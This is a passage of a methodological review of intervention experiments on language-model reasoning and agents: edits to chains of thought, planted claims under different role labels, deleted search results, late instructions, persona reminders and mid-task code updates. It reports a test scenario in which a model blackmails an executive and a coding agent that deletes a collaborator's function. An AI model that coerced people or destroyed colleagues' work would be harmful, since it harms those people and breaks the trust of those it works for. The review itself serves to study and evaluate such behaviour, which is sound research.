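|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 |
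| Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 |

Macar and colleagues explain that foreign sentences often fit the context badly, so the model ignores or soon overwrites them. But the model immediately ignoring some sentences can't be the whole explanation. If a sentence reduced blackmail by 40 points whenever the model responded to it, and the model ignored it a quarter of the time, the measured reduction would still be 30 points. So the model must often return to blackmail later, or change its plan without becoming less coercive. In one example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model to consider telling others about the executive's affair.

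The choice of positions doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences at the five points in each chain where resampling had changed the outcome most, which could have favoured resampled sentences, but they found a similar pattern at randomly chosen positions.

The model continues from the text alone, so a resampled sentence would have the same effect if typed by hand. The advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from what they say and how well they fit. For example, one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", followed a far-fetched idea about getting the executive's passcode from his lover. A generic "But I'm not sure" also expresses doubt, but it is less clear what the doubt is about.

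A null result from a handwritten doubt therefore shows only that adding those words at that point changed little, not that doubt plays no part in the model's decisions. Sentences the model didn't write can still have a substantial effect. On maths problems, the models ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), replacing a robot policy's reasoning with the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to a corrupted instruction. Corrupting the reasoning while leaving the instruction correct lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

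An edit can also fail because the model recognizes that it didn't write the text, but asking the model whether it noticed is an unreliable check. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference, such as its choice between indie and blockbuster games. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never said that unaltered text wasn't its own. In 25% of cases where the insertion was in its reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference but didn't identify the insertion. In another 11%, it identified the insertion but had still adopted the preference the insertion argued for.

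Formatting can also reveal an edit. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation software had added hidden tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for denying that it had written the text. Removing the tags substantially changed how often it denied writing the text.

### Edits at 10% to 90% of the reasoning

The position of an edit affects how much work the model has left, which makes edits at different positions hard to compare. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open-weight models on 600 maths problems that all nine had solved. They cut each chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven edits there, and let the same model continue eight times. These are the percentages of continuations that reached the right answer, averaged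 over the nine models:

| Edit | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | 96.0 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Add a false mathematical fact | 96.1 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| Add a wrong step | 95.3 | 97.0 | 98.1 |
| Insert random characters into the last step | 93.0 | 95.2 | 96.7 |
| Replace the last step with Wikipedia text | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Replace the last step with the start of unrelated reasoning | 86.2 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
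| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | 86.5 | 92.4 | 96.3 |

The experiment didn't include continuations from unedited reasoning, so the best available baseline is the correct step. The same outside model wrote the correct and wrong steps, so the correct step is a reasonable placebo for the wrong one. Compared with the correct step, the wrong step lowered accuracy by less than 1 point at all three positions.

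Every edit in the table leaves accuracy closer to 100% when made at 90% than at 10%. But accuracy after a correct step also rises, from 96.0% to 98.5%. After a cut at 10%, the model still has to solve most of the problem, while after a cut at 90%, the text that was kept may already contain the answer. All the chains had led to correct answers, so a later cut also keeps more sound reasoning.

Compared with a correct step at the same position, paraphrasing lowers performance by 9.5 points at the 10% position and 2.2 points at the 90% position. Wikipedia text lowers it by 5.3 and 6.2 points respectively, so its harm doesn't fade at the later position. The slight increase comes from one model, QwQ-32B. Without that model, the drop is about 4 points at both positions.

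Later paraphrases also change more text, because paraphrasing rewrites everything before the cut. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing does harm by removing expressions of doubt, which help models detect errors. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in ordinary reasoning but only 7.6% after a paraphrase. Some of the harm may instead come from lost content, since a model rated only 93% of the maths paraphrases equivalent to the originals.

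To test the role of doubt, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after each edit on a set of logic problems. When the edit was unrelated reasoning at the 10% mark, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems that the models solved in most of their attempts by 20.5 percentage points. For the other edits at that position, the gain was between 0.6 and 3.2 points.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss an edit's effect. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still solved at least 98% of the maths problems after Wikipedia text was inserted, but its reasoning was on average 54% longer. That extra reasoning could make an agent with a limit on steps or tokens fail a task it would otherwise complete.

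### The same claim under a different label

Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the model, the user, a tool or the system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions, they left the claim in the reasoning and repeated it word for word under a label other than the model's. For each of 12 combinations of model and subject, they used 30 tasks on which the model had not corrected the claim without being asked to audit.

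An outside label could make the models much more likely to reject the claim explicitly. At least one label significantly increased explicit rejection in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in nine after correction for multiple comparisons.

Repeating the claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tested the repetition and the label separately. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B on maths:

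| How the claim appeared | Explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Once, in the model's reasoning | 16.7% |
| Twice, both times in the model's reasoning | 23.3% |
| Repeated in brackets or a similar wrapper with no role label | 33.3% to 40.0% |
| Repeated in a system message with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| Repeated in a system message tagged as memory | 70.0% |

The last two rows have the same claim and system role, but changing the tag makes a 40-point difference. The best label also varies. On maths, Llama-3.3-70B gained 87 points when the claim appeared as a memory but only 3 when it appeared as a tool result.

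These figures measure how often the model called the claim wrong, not how often it solved the problem. Qwen2.5-72B's final-answer accuracy was 76.7% without the repeated claim and 80.0% with the memory version, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. Neither change was significant, but with only 30 tasks per condition, the experiment could have missed a large effect. An experimenter who scored only final answers might have concluded that the label had no effect.

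In a separate test on maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B normally solved, the label did affect the answer. The model adopted a wrong claim 83% of the time when it appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. When the claim was labelled as memory, adding an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the adoption rate to 70%.

### Deleting one search result

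A search agent's history also contains documents, and an experimenter can test a document's effect by removing it. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) did this in *Bridge Evidence* with Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA questions. The agent could search up to four times and saw up to ten passages per search. For each passage the agent had seen, they deleted it from the results and replayed the run from that step.

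For one question, the agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so a reader couldn't answer the question from that passage alone. The agent used her name in its next search and found the answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such passages bridge evidence.

They measured a passage's causal usefulness by comparing the original run with the replay. Let $\Delta_a$ be the loss in answer quality after the deletion, $\Delta_q$ the loss in quality of the next search's results, and $\Delta_e$ the number of extra turns the agent needed. Rescaling each quantity by its observed range and adding them gives

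$$\text{CTU} = \frac{\Delta_a + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_q + 1}{2} + \frac{\Delta_e + 2}{5}$$

Under counterfactual trajectory utility (CTU), a deletion that changes nothing scores $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4$, and a higher score means the passage helped. The total can hide a conflict between its parts. If a deletion improves the answer by 0.3 but adds one turn, the score is $1.4 - 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.45$, so the passage counts as useful even though the answer was better without it.

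The comparison measure, static usefulness, is how much a separate reader's answer improves when the reader receives the passage along with the question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues obtained 23,322 observations from 1,000 sampled questions, after excluding runs that ended in a single turn. The rank correlation between static and causal usefulness was −0.026, practically zero.

The two measures can disagree for more than one reason. A passage can help by improving the next search, as the Lingle passage shows, or it can contain an answer the agent already knows. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classify 35.7% of the observations as bridge evidence, meaning they have high causal but low static usefulness. As they acknowledge, this percentage is not a separate finding. Only 3.3% of observations had positive static usefulness and 36.9% had high causal usefulness, so two unrelated measures with these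 rates would put 35.6% in that group.

Random variation could also produce a correlation near zero. If only a tenth of the variation in each measure reflected real usefulness, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.05. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had the agent always choose its most probable next token, but they did not replay runs with nothing deleted to measure how much the results varied on their own. The average CTU was 1.391, slightly below the no-effect score, so the deletions helped about as much as they hurt. Many of the passages counted as useful may have scored that way because of chance or small changes in the prompt.

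The search system's own relevance scores are spread more evenly than the reader's, and using them instead gave a similar correlation of −0.016. This answers the objection that the reader almost never rated a passage as useful, but it doesn't remove the noise in CTU.

To support their explanation, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that names concentrated in relevant passages appeared in the next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. But some of those names may already have been in the question. Names from bridge passages appeared in the next search less often (3.2%) than names from passages with low scores on both measures (4.5%), although this comparison used a stricter cutoff for causal usefulness.

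### One name for several interventions

"Remove a document" can mean deleting it from one set of results, barring it for the rest of the run, or replacing it with the next-ranked document. The choice matters when documents overlap. If two passages both name Linda Lingle, deleting only one may change nothing and make that passage look useless, while deleting both would leave the agent without her name.

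"Insert a doubt" is equally vague, so it doesn't satisfy consistency, the assumption that an intervention is one well-defined thing. If a study uses several versions, it measures their average effect,

$$\tau = \sum_v w_v\,\tau_v$$

where $\tau_v$ is the effect of version $v$ and $w_v$ is its share of the insertions. Suppose resampled doubts reduce blackmail by 40 points and handwritten ones by 2. A study with equal numbers of each would report a reduction of 21 points, and a study with only handwritten doubts would report 2, although both could describe their intervention as inserting a doubt.

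An experimenter can make the average effect across versions of an intervention meaningful by listing the versions in advance, with their wording, apparent source and role, and assigning them at random. More runs with a single wording won't show whether another wording would work. When Chen and colleagues tried five wordings of their audit request on Qwen2.5-72B, the gain from the memory label ranged from 7 to 53 points and averaged 31. Their main experiment used the wording that gave the 53-point gain.

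## Supplying missing information early or late

Changing when a message arrives can make it a different intervention, even if the wording stays the same. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it partway through the run. Late information about the goal was worthless on one benchmark but kept about two-thirds of its value on another. An agent that gets the information late also has more finished work to correct and may have fewer steps left, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects from timing.

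### What the agents lacked and when they got it

The tasks come from a collection by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, who deleted one or two pieces of information from complete instructions. The missing piece could be any of these:

- the goal, such as the file format the user wants
- a constraint, such as whether "top customers" means by revenue or by number of orders
- an input, such as which database holds the customer table
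- context, such as which team "the team" refers to

Pu and colleagues then ran agents on the incomplete instructions to see how much the omissions mattered. In 19 of the 84 tasks that Gulati and colleagues chose, the agents had reliably worked out the missing information themselves, so supplying it should make little difference at any time.

Of the 84 tasks, 36 are short tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, 30 are office tasks in a simulated firm from TheAgentCompany, and 18 are software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model tried each task three times with complete instructions, three times with incomplete ones, and three times with the missing information supplied at each of five points in the run, for a total of 6,048 runs. The information came as a casual message from the user,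 such as a request for the result in CSV format.

To place the message, Gulati and colleagues took the average number of actions $B$ in the model's three runs with complete instructions. For a position $f$ of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, the message follows action

$$a = \max(1, \lfloor fB \rfloor)$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If $B$ is 20, the five positions are actions 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. If $B$ is 6, they are actions 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, so "10%" and "30%" are the same moment. If $B$ is 1 or 2, all five positions are action 1.

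Gulati and colleagues kept the SWE-Bench Pro tasks with a length of 1 to preserve the sample size. These tasks flatten the curve because their "90%" runs got the message as early as their "10%" runs. If a third of the tasks were like this, a 30-point fall on the rest would appear as a 20-point fall overall.

An agent without the information may also finish before the message is due, since $B$ comes from runs with complete instructions. In one example in the appendix, every model had already delivered the wrong file format by the 90% position. Gulati and colleagues state no rule for such runs, and the choice matters:

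- Scoring the run as it ended pulls the late result towards the result with no information.
- Sending the message anyway gives the agent another turn, which a run without information never gets.
- Dropping the run leaves only the slower ones, which may be on harder tasks.

### The results by benchmark

A task counts as passed if at least one of the three tries succeeds. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time on every try would pass 66% of tasks by this measure, and a task on which late information cuts the successes from three to one shows no change at all. These are the main results, as the share of model–task pairs passed:

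| Missing information | None supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
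| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Position had the clearest effect for goals on MCP-Atlas, where 14 of 18 pairs passed with the message at 10% and 7 passed with it at 90%. If every pair that passed at 90% also passed at 10%, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.016. But up to four models attempted each task, so some pairs share a task, and this is weaker evidence than 18 separate tasks would provide.

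According to the abstract, delaying any kind of information past the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. The full table doesn't support this. It covers 11 combinations of benchmark and missing information, each with one result for a message at 70% and one for a message at 90%. Of these 22 results, 12 are above the corresponding result with no information, 4 are equal, and 6 are below.

Most of the six shortfalls are tiny. For goals on MCP-Atlas, 0.39 and 0.40 are consistent with 7 of 18 pairs and 8 of 20, because the table's columns without a message can include a few extra pairs. The largest shortfall, 20 points for context on MCP-Atlas, amounts to one pair out of five. The next largest, 8 points for inputs on MCP-Atlas at 90%, is smaller than its standard error of about 12 points if the two groups are independent.

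On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight late results are 12 to 35 points above the result with no information. Gulati and colleagues note that information about constraints still helped there at every position. The gain for goals at 90%, from 0.46 to 0.71, is a little under two standard errors, so it would not be conclusive on its own.

The group sizes in the table are also too large. The rows for TheAgentCompany add up to 130 pairs, but 30 tasks and three models make at most 90. The rows for SWE-Bench Pro add up to 88, but 18 tasks allow only 54. Gulati and colleagues state that each pair belongs to only one row. If some pairs appear in more than one, the four favourable rows on SWE-Bench Pro partly repeat the same evidence.

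Gulati and colleagues correlated the models' pass rates across tasks to show that the timing effects come from the tasks rather than from particular models. The rank correlations were 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 over all three benchmarks. But pass rates would correlate even if timing had no effect, because a hard task is hard for every model. The correlations are highest on TheAgentCompany, where the position of the message made almost no difference.

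In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could ask for the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. However, their estimate of the best time to supply missing information about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, supplying that information early gave no advantage.

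### The commitment bound

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Let $\text{VOI}(t)$ be the value of the information at time $t$, meaning how much it raises the chance of success. Let $C(t)$ be the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. Their bound is

$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,(1 - C(t))$$

The agent can't undo actions it has already committed to, so the information can help only with the actions that remain. $C$ was expected to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because the goal affects every later action, and more slowly when an input is missing.

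The bound doesn't always hold, because many actions can be undone or easily corrected. Suppose an agent takes nine actions to build a report as a JSON file and then learns that the user wants CSV. If all nine actions depended on the format, $C$ is 100% and the bound implies that the information has no value, yet a single conversion command could complete the task. In another run, only one of nine actions might depend on the missing information, but if that action was an email to the wrong customer, the agent may no longer be able to complete the task. The value of late information depends on whether the agent can repair the consequences of its earlier actions, which a count of those actions doesn't measure.

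Gulati and colleagues did not measure $C$, so they could not test the bound directly. The table does show what $C$ would have to be. Rearranging the bound gives

$$C(t) \le 1 - \frac{\text{VOI}(t)}{\text{VOI}(0)}$$

For goals on SWE-Bench Pro, complete instructions add $0.83 - 0.46 = 0.37$ and a message at 90% adds $0.71 - 0.46 = 0.25$. Under the bound, at most about a third of the actions before the message can have depended on the goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the goal shapes every later step. For goals on MCP-Atlas, a message at 90% adds nothing, so the bound allows any value of $C$. A falling curve therefore can't confirm the bound unless someone measures $C$ separately.

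The closest available measure of $C$ is what Gulati and colleagues call wasted compute, the share of actions before the message that don't appear in the run with complete instructions. On MCP-Atlas, this was 38% for messages sent 10% of the way through. Using it for $C$ would cap the value of goal information at $0.40 \times 0.62 = 0.25$, but the message at 10% was worth 0.38. The wasted-compute figure covers all kinds of missing information and counts useful exploration as waste, so this isn't a fair refutation.

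One result violates the bound for every value of $C$. Under the bound, information can't help more after a delay than at the start. But for inputs on SWE-Bench Pro, the message at 10% raised the pass rate from 0.63 to 1.00, while complete instructions raised it only to 0.83.

Chance could explain this. The figures are consistent with 24 of 24 pairs passing with the message and 20 of 24 passing with complete instructions. If these are the same 24 pairs, four passed only with the message and none passed only with complete instructions, which gives an exact p-value of 0.125. In the context row, agents with complete instructions passed less often than agents that never got the missing piece, so chance or some other disturbance must affect that row too.

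Gulati and colleagues also suggest that an agent may notice a fact more easily in a separate message than inside a long prompt. The interruption itself may have helped too, but the experiment had no placebo message to test this. A placebo would be most useful at the 90% point on SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent could fix errors unrelated to the missing information just by looking at its finished code again.

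### Separating timing from remaining work

An agent told "please use CSV" 10% of the way through a run can use that to choose a plan, but an agent told at 90% has to find and change everything it built for another format. The step limit can make this harder. Gulati and colleagues call $B$ an action budget but don't specify whether runs had to stop after $B$ actions. If runs did have to stop there, an agent with a budget of 10 would have one action left after a message at 90%.

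Let $V(h, k)$ be the chance of success when the message arrives after history $h$ with $k$ steps left. With $e$ for early and $l$ for late, the loss from a delay has two parts:

$$V(h_e, k_e) - V(h_l, k_l) = \big[V(h_e, k_e) - V(h_l, k_e)\big] + \big[V(h_l, k_e) - V(h_l, k_l)\big]$$

The first bracket compares early and late messages with equal steps left, so it measures the effect of the work already done. The second measures the effect of having fewer steps left. Suppose runs have a limit of 20 steps, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time when the message comes after step 2 and 40% when it comes after step 18. If the agent succeeds 75% of the time when the limit is raised so that the late message also leaves 18 steps, then the limit accounts for 35 of the 40 percentage points lost, and the work already done accounts for 5.

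Cutting the early run short instead would give a very different answer. With only two steps left after step 2, the agent has barely started and might succeed 10% of the time, so the late message would seem 30 points better. Both runs would have the same number of steps left, but the early one would have more work left to do, so an experimenter should normally extend the late run rather than shorten the early one.

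No single comparison answers every question about timing, but these separate the main parts:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| From one saved state, the message against no message | The value of intervening at that moment |
| From one saved state, the message against a neutral one | The value of its content at that moment |
| Early and late messages with equal steps left | The effect of the work already done |
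| A late message with the usual limit and with extra steps | The effect of the step limit |
| A late message against a fresh start with the information and equal steps | Whether the existing work is worth keeping |

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used two of these ideas without supplying any information. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success with whatever remained of a 100-step budget. As a control, they repeated some of the continuations with all 100 steps available. In six of 10 runs, the largest drops in the chance of success under the two budgets were within three steps of each other. In the other four, the largest drop came later with the full budget, so part of the original decline came from the shrinking budget.

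Shen and colleagues also compared continuing a run with restarting it using only the remaining steps. Restarting at the best point, according to their measurements, raised expected success from 44% to 57%. The work an agent has already done can therefore be worse than no work, even when the new attempt has fewer steps than the first.

More steps help only if the agent knows how to use them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which an agent estimates galaxies' redshifts. Without extra information, raising the step limit lowered the average score from −0.43 to −0.71. With information about the required interface, raising the limit improved the score from −0.61 to −0.38. The information therefore lowered the score by 0.18 under the smaller limit and raised it by 0.33 under the larger one. This is a single case study, but it shows why a curve measured under one step limit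 may not apply under another.

Later information can even do better than early information. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, sent agents an essential addition or correction to a request while they worked on 165 web tasks. These are the success rates in percent for two models:

| Model | No update | At 20% | At 40% | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
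| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 |

Opus did 10 points better with the latest update than with the earliest. That difference could be due to chance if the runs are independent, but both models did far better with a late update than with none. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to do worse with later updates, but its results at the last three positions are identical to DeepSeek V3.1's on every website, which suggests a copying error in the table.

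Zou and colleagues also made sure that every run reached its insertion point. They first let the agent finish the task without the update, then replayed that run up to the chosen percentage of its own length and inserted the message there. With Gulati and colleagues' method, the runs still going at 90% may differ from those that ended earlier, just as the coding runs that reached a fifth failure differed from the others.

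To study how quickly agents adapt, Zou and colleagues counted how many tasks agents completed within a given number of actions after an update at 60%. When the update added a requirement, Opus had succeeded in about 50% of tasks after 10 actions and 55% after 30. A step limit that leaves 10 actions would barely lower its success rate on these tasks, but one that leaves only two could lower it a lot. Repeating this count for each insertion point, with enough steps after every update, would test the effect of timing when agents have the same number of steps left.

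Some studies of early and late information change more than one message. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that questioned a simulated client before writing any code with agents that continued asking while they coded. With one model, 30 tasks passed only when the questions came first, and 7 passed only when they continued. With the other, the counts were 29 and 3. The difference is large, but the agents chose their own questions and may have received different answers. The result supports settling requirements before coding, but it does not show what happens when the same answer arrives later.

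### Fixed and triggered reminders

When a rule decides the timing of interventions, their number can change too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared reminders on a fixed schedule with reminders triggered by the agent's behaviour. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, a model played a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Every four turns, four judge models scored the symptoms the student showed from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first of the seven scorings to 7.6 at the last.

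The fixed schedule sent a reminder after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. The triggered one could send a reminder after any checkpoint from 2 to 6, and did so when the score had moved at least 4.3 or 4.4 points, depending on the persona, from its value at the first checkpoint. A reminder either repeated the full persona description or briefly told the model to remember it, and it applied only to the model's next reply. Leins and colleagues later added a fixed schedule with five reminders, in separate runs:

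| Reminder | Schedule | Reminders per conversation | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 |
| Full description | Triggered | 4 (median) | 12.9 |
| Full description | Fixed, added later | 5 | 13.6 |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 |
| Short reminder | Triggered | 5 (median) | 10.6 |
| Short reminder | Fixed, added later | 5 | 12.2 |

The triggered schedules usually sent more reminders than the original fixed ones but had no clear advantage. After the second checkpoint, the score fell 2.39 points per checkpoint without reminders. It fell 0.11 points per checkpoint more slowly with triggered reminders than with fixed ones (95% interval −0.08 to 0.29). Any benefit from the extra reminders would have favoured the triggered schedules, so this comparison is not evidence that their timing was better.

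Triggered reminders did better than fixed ones at checkpoints 4 and 6, but the fixed schedule sent no reminder between checkpoints 3 and 4 or between 5 and 6. Sending fixed reminders after every checkpoint from 2 to 6 raised the score at checkpoint 6 by 4.6 points for the full description and 3.4 for the short reminder. The advantage of triggered reminders may therefore come from how recently a reminder had arrived, not from the trigger sending reminders at better moments.

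A third kind of triggered message had a much larger effect. Another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote specific instructions for correcting the difference. This slowed the decline by 87% with a median of three messages, and the final score was 18.9. The number of messages was low partly because they worked, since a conversation that stays on target triggers fewer of them. Leins and colleagues did not test these instructions on a fixed schedule, so it is unclear whether the trigger contributed anything. The instructions also used the same 18 symptom ratings that made up the outcome, so the model may have learned to satisfy the judges without playing the student more faithfully.

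Leins and colleagues recommend matching the number of interventions in future comparisons. One way is to count the reminders in each triggered conversation and send the same number at random moments in another conversation with the same model and persona. The critic experiment used a similar control, rolling back actions at random moments. In the reminder experiment, however, at least half the conversations with triggered short reminders received all five possible reminders, which leaves no other moments to choose from. The trigger would need a higher threshold for this test to reveal much about timing.

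## Changing the code while an agent works on it

An intervention that changes the code or the goal can also change what the agent has to do to succeed. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved coding agents' runs partway through and continued each one twice, once unchanged and once with an update to the code, tools, goal or evidence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the updated ones. The updated continuations had to meet extra requirements, so the 43-point drop does not isolate the effect of interrupting an agent on a fixed task.

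### Twelve kinds of update

The benchmark has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change. Huang and colleagues built them from 23 repair tasks, so many scenarios share a task.

| What changes | What the agent must then do |
|---|---|
| A user adds valid code where the agent is editing | Keep that code and finish the task |
| A user changes an interface or data format | Meet the new format and stay compatible where required |
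| A collaborator changes the target code or something it uses directly | Build on the change |
| A collaborator changes a more distant dependency | Allow for the change and preserve it |
| A process, port, lock or cache changes | Restore a working state without disturbing the rest |
| A tool's session, permissions or protocol change | Switch to the current interface |
| An outside operation's real result differs from its reported one | Check the record and undo only what is authorised |
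| A hidden constraint on the same goal becomes visible | Meet the constraint |
| Feedback corrects an earlier belief | Apply the correction and keep to it |
| The user revises the goal | Follow the new goal and any old requirements still in force |
| A result describes an earlier state | Get a fresh result |
| A result belongs to another request, branch or session | Check its source and verify the right state |

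Every update had to be relevant and recoverable. To check relevance, Huang and colleagues tested a prepared solution that ignored the update. This solution had to pass in the unchanged continuation and fail in the updated one. To check recoverability, they required a reference solution to pass using only the tools the agent would have. A second solution that worked differently also had to pass.

These checks exclude updates that no agent could handle. They also mean that an agent should fail if it ignores the update, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary changes to a shared repository make an agent fail.

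Because both continuations start from the same saved state, small errors in restoring it don't bias the comparison.

### Paired success and retention

For one scenario and one position of the update, let $C$ be 1 if the unchanged continuation succeeds and $S$ be 1 if the updated one does. Let $P$ be 1 if the agent had already finished correctly before the update was due. The two main measures are

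$$\text{paired success} = \mathbb{E}[CS + P], \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[CS]}{\mathbb{E}[C]}$$

A pair never gets credit for both $CS$ and $P$. The averages cover nine positions and give each kind of change equal weight.

Huang and colleagues describe 24 pairs in detail, two for each kind of change, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent:

| | Updated continuation succeeded | Updated continuation failed |
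|---|---|---|
| Unchanged continuation succeeded | 4 | 7 |
| Unchanged continuation failed | 0 | 13 |

Both continuations succeeded in 4 of 24 pairs, so paired success is 17%. The unchanged continuation succeeded in 11 pairs, and the updated one also succeeded in 4 of those, so retention is 36%. By contrast, an agent that solved only two of the 24 tasks, the same two with and without the update, would have 100% retention but 8% paired success.

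Over the full benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20.34% and its retention was 30.20%. It succeeded only with the update in another 4.45% of pairs (24.79% minus 20.34%).

Even with no update, chance would keep retention below 100%, as it does in plain reruns. The earlier formula gives an expected retention of $1 - (1-\text{ICC})(1-\mu)$, so with an ICC of 0.7, GPT-6 Astra would retain about 90% of its successes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the model's randomness, but chance is unlikely to explain a retention of 30%.

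All 17 systems did worse with updates, and none had any paired success on changes to a tool's session or changes that left the agent with stale evidence. Because every kind of change has equal weight, GPT-6 Astra's average on the other ten kinds is 24.4%.

In one stale-evidence case, GPT-5.6 Sol restored access to the current evidence, edited the code correctly and passed the original tests. It still failed the case, partly because it never fetched the evidence again after restoring access.

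The two zeros don't necessarily mean that agents can't handle these changes, because a pair also scores zero when the unchanged continuation fails. In all four detailed cases from these two kinds, GPT-5.6 Sol failed both with and without the update. The reference solutions show that success was possible, but their author knew what the checks required.

### What the fall combines

A continuation succeeds only if it passes every check that applies to it. Without an update, the main checks are that the code does what the task requires and that the agent preserved what it should. An update can add checks that the agent carried out recovery steps in order and looked at the current state before editing. If an agent's code were as good as before, but the agent passed each of two extra checks 80% of the time, independently, its success rate would fall from 67% to $0.67 \times 0.8 \times 0.8$, or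 43%.

In five of the seven pairs that GPT-5.6 Sol lost after an update, its code still passed the original task's tests. One task, from the web framework Django, was to make an operation that adds a database index cancel out with a later one that removes it. A collaborator then added a function to decide when such operations may cancel. The agent first called that function, then deleted it and compared the names directly. All 39 original tests passed, but the run failed because the collaborator's function was gone.

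A benchmark should count deleting a colleague's work as a fault, but this is a failure at a task that the unchanged continuation didn't include. The fall therefore combines the disruption caused by the update with any difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

An agent that got the updated task from the start would help to separate them. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be its success rate on the original task, $V_{\text{new}}$ its rate when the updated code, tools and goal are in place from the first step, and $V_{\text{mid}}$ its rate when the update comes partway through. Then

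$$V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{mid}} = (V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}) + (V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{mid}})$$

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of receiving the update during the work. If GPT-6 Astra solved 40% of the updated tasks when it had the update from the start, about 27 points of the 43-point drop would come from harder tasks and about 15 from the disruption. If it solved 65%, nearly all of the drop would come from the disruption.

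Huang and colleagues tested every scenario with the update in place at the start, but only with reference solutions. These tests show that the updated tasks can be solved, but they don't measure how often an agent would solve them.

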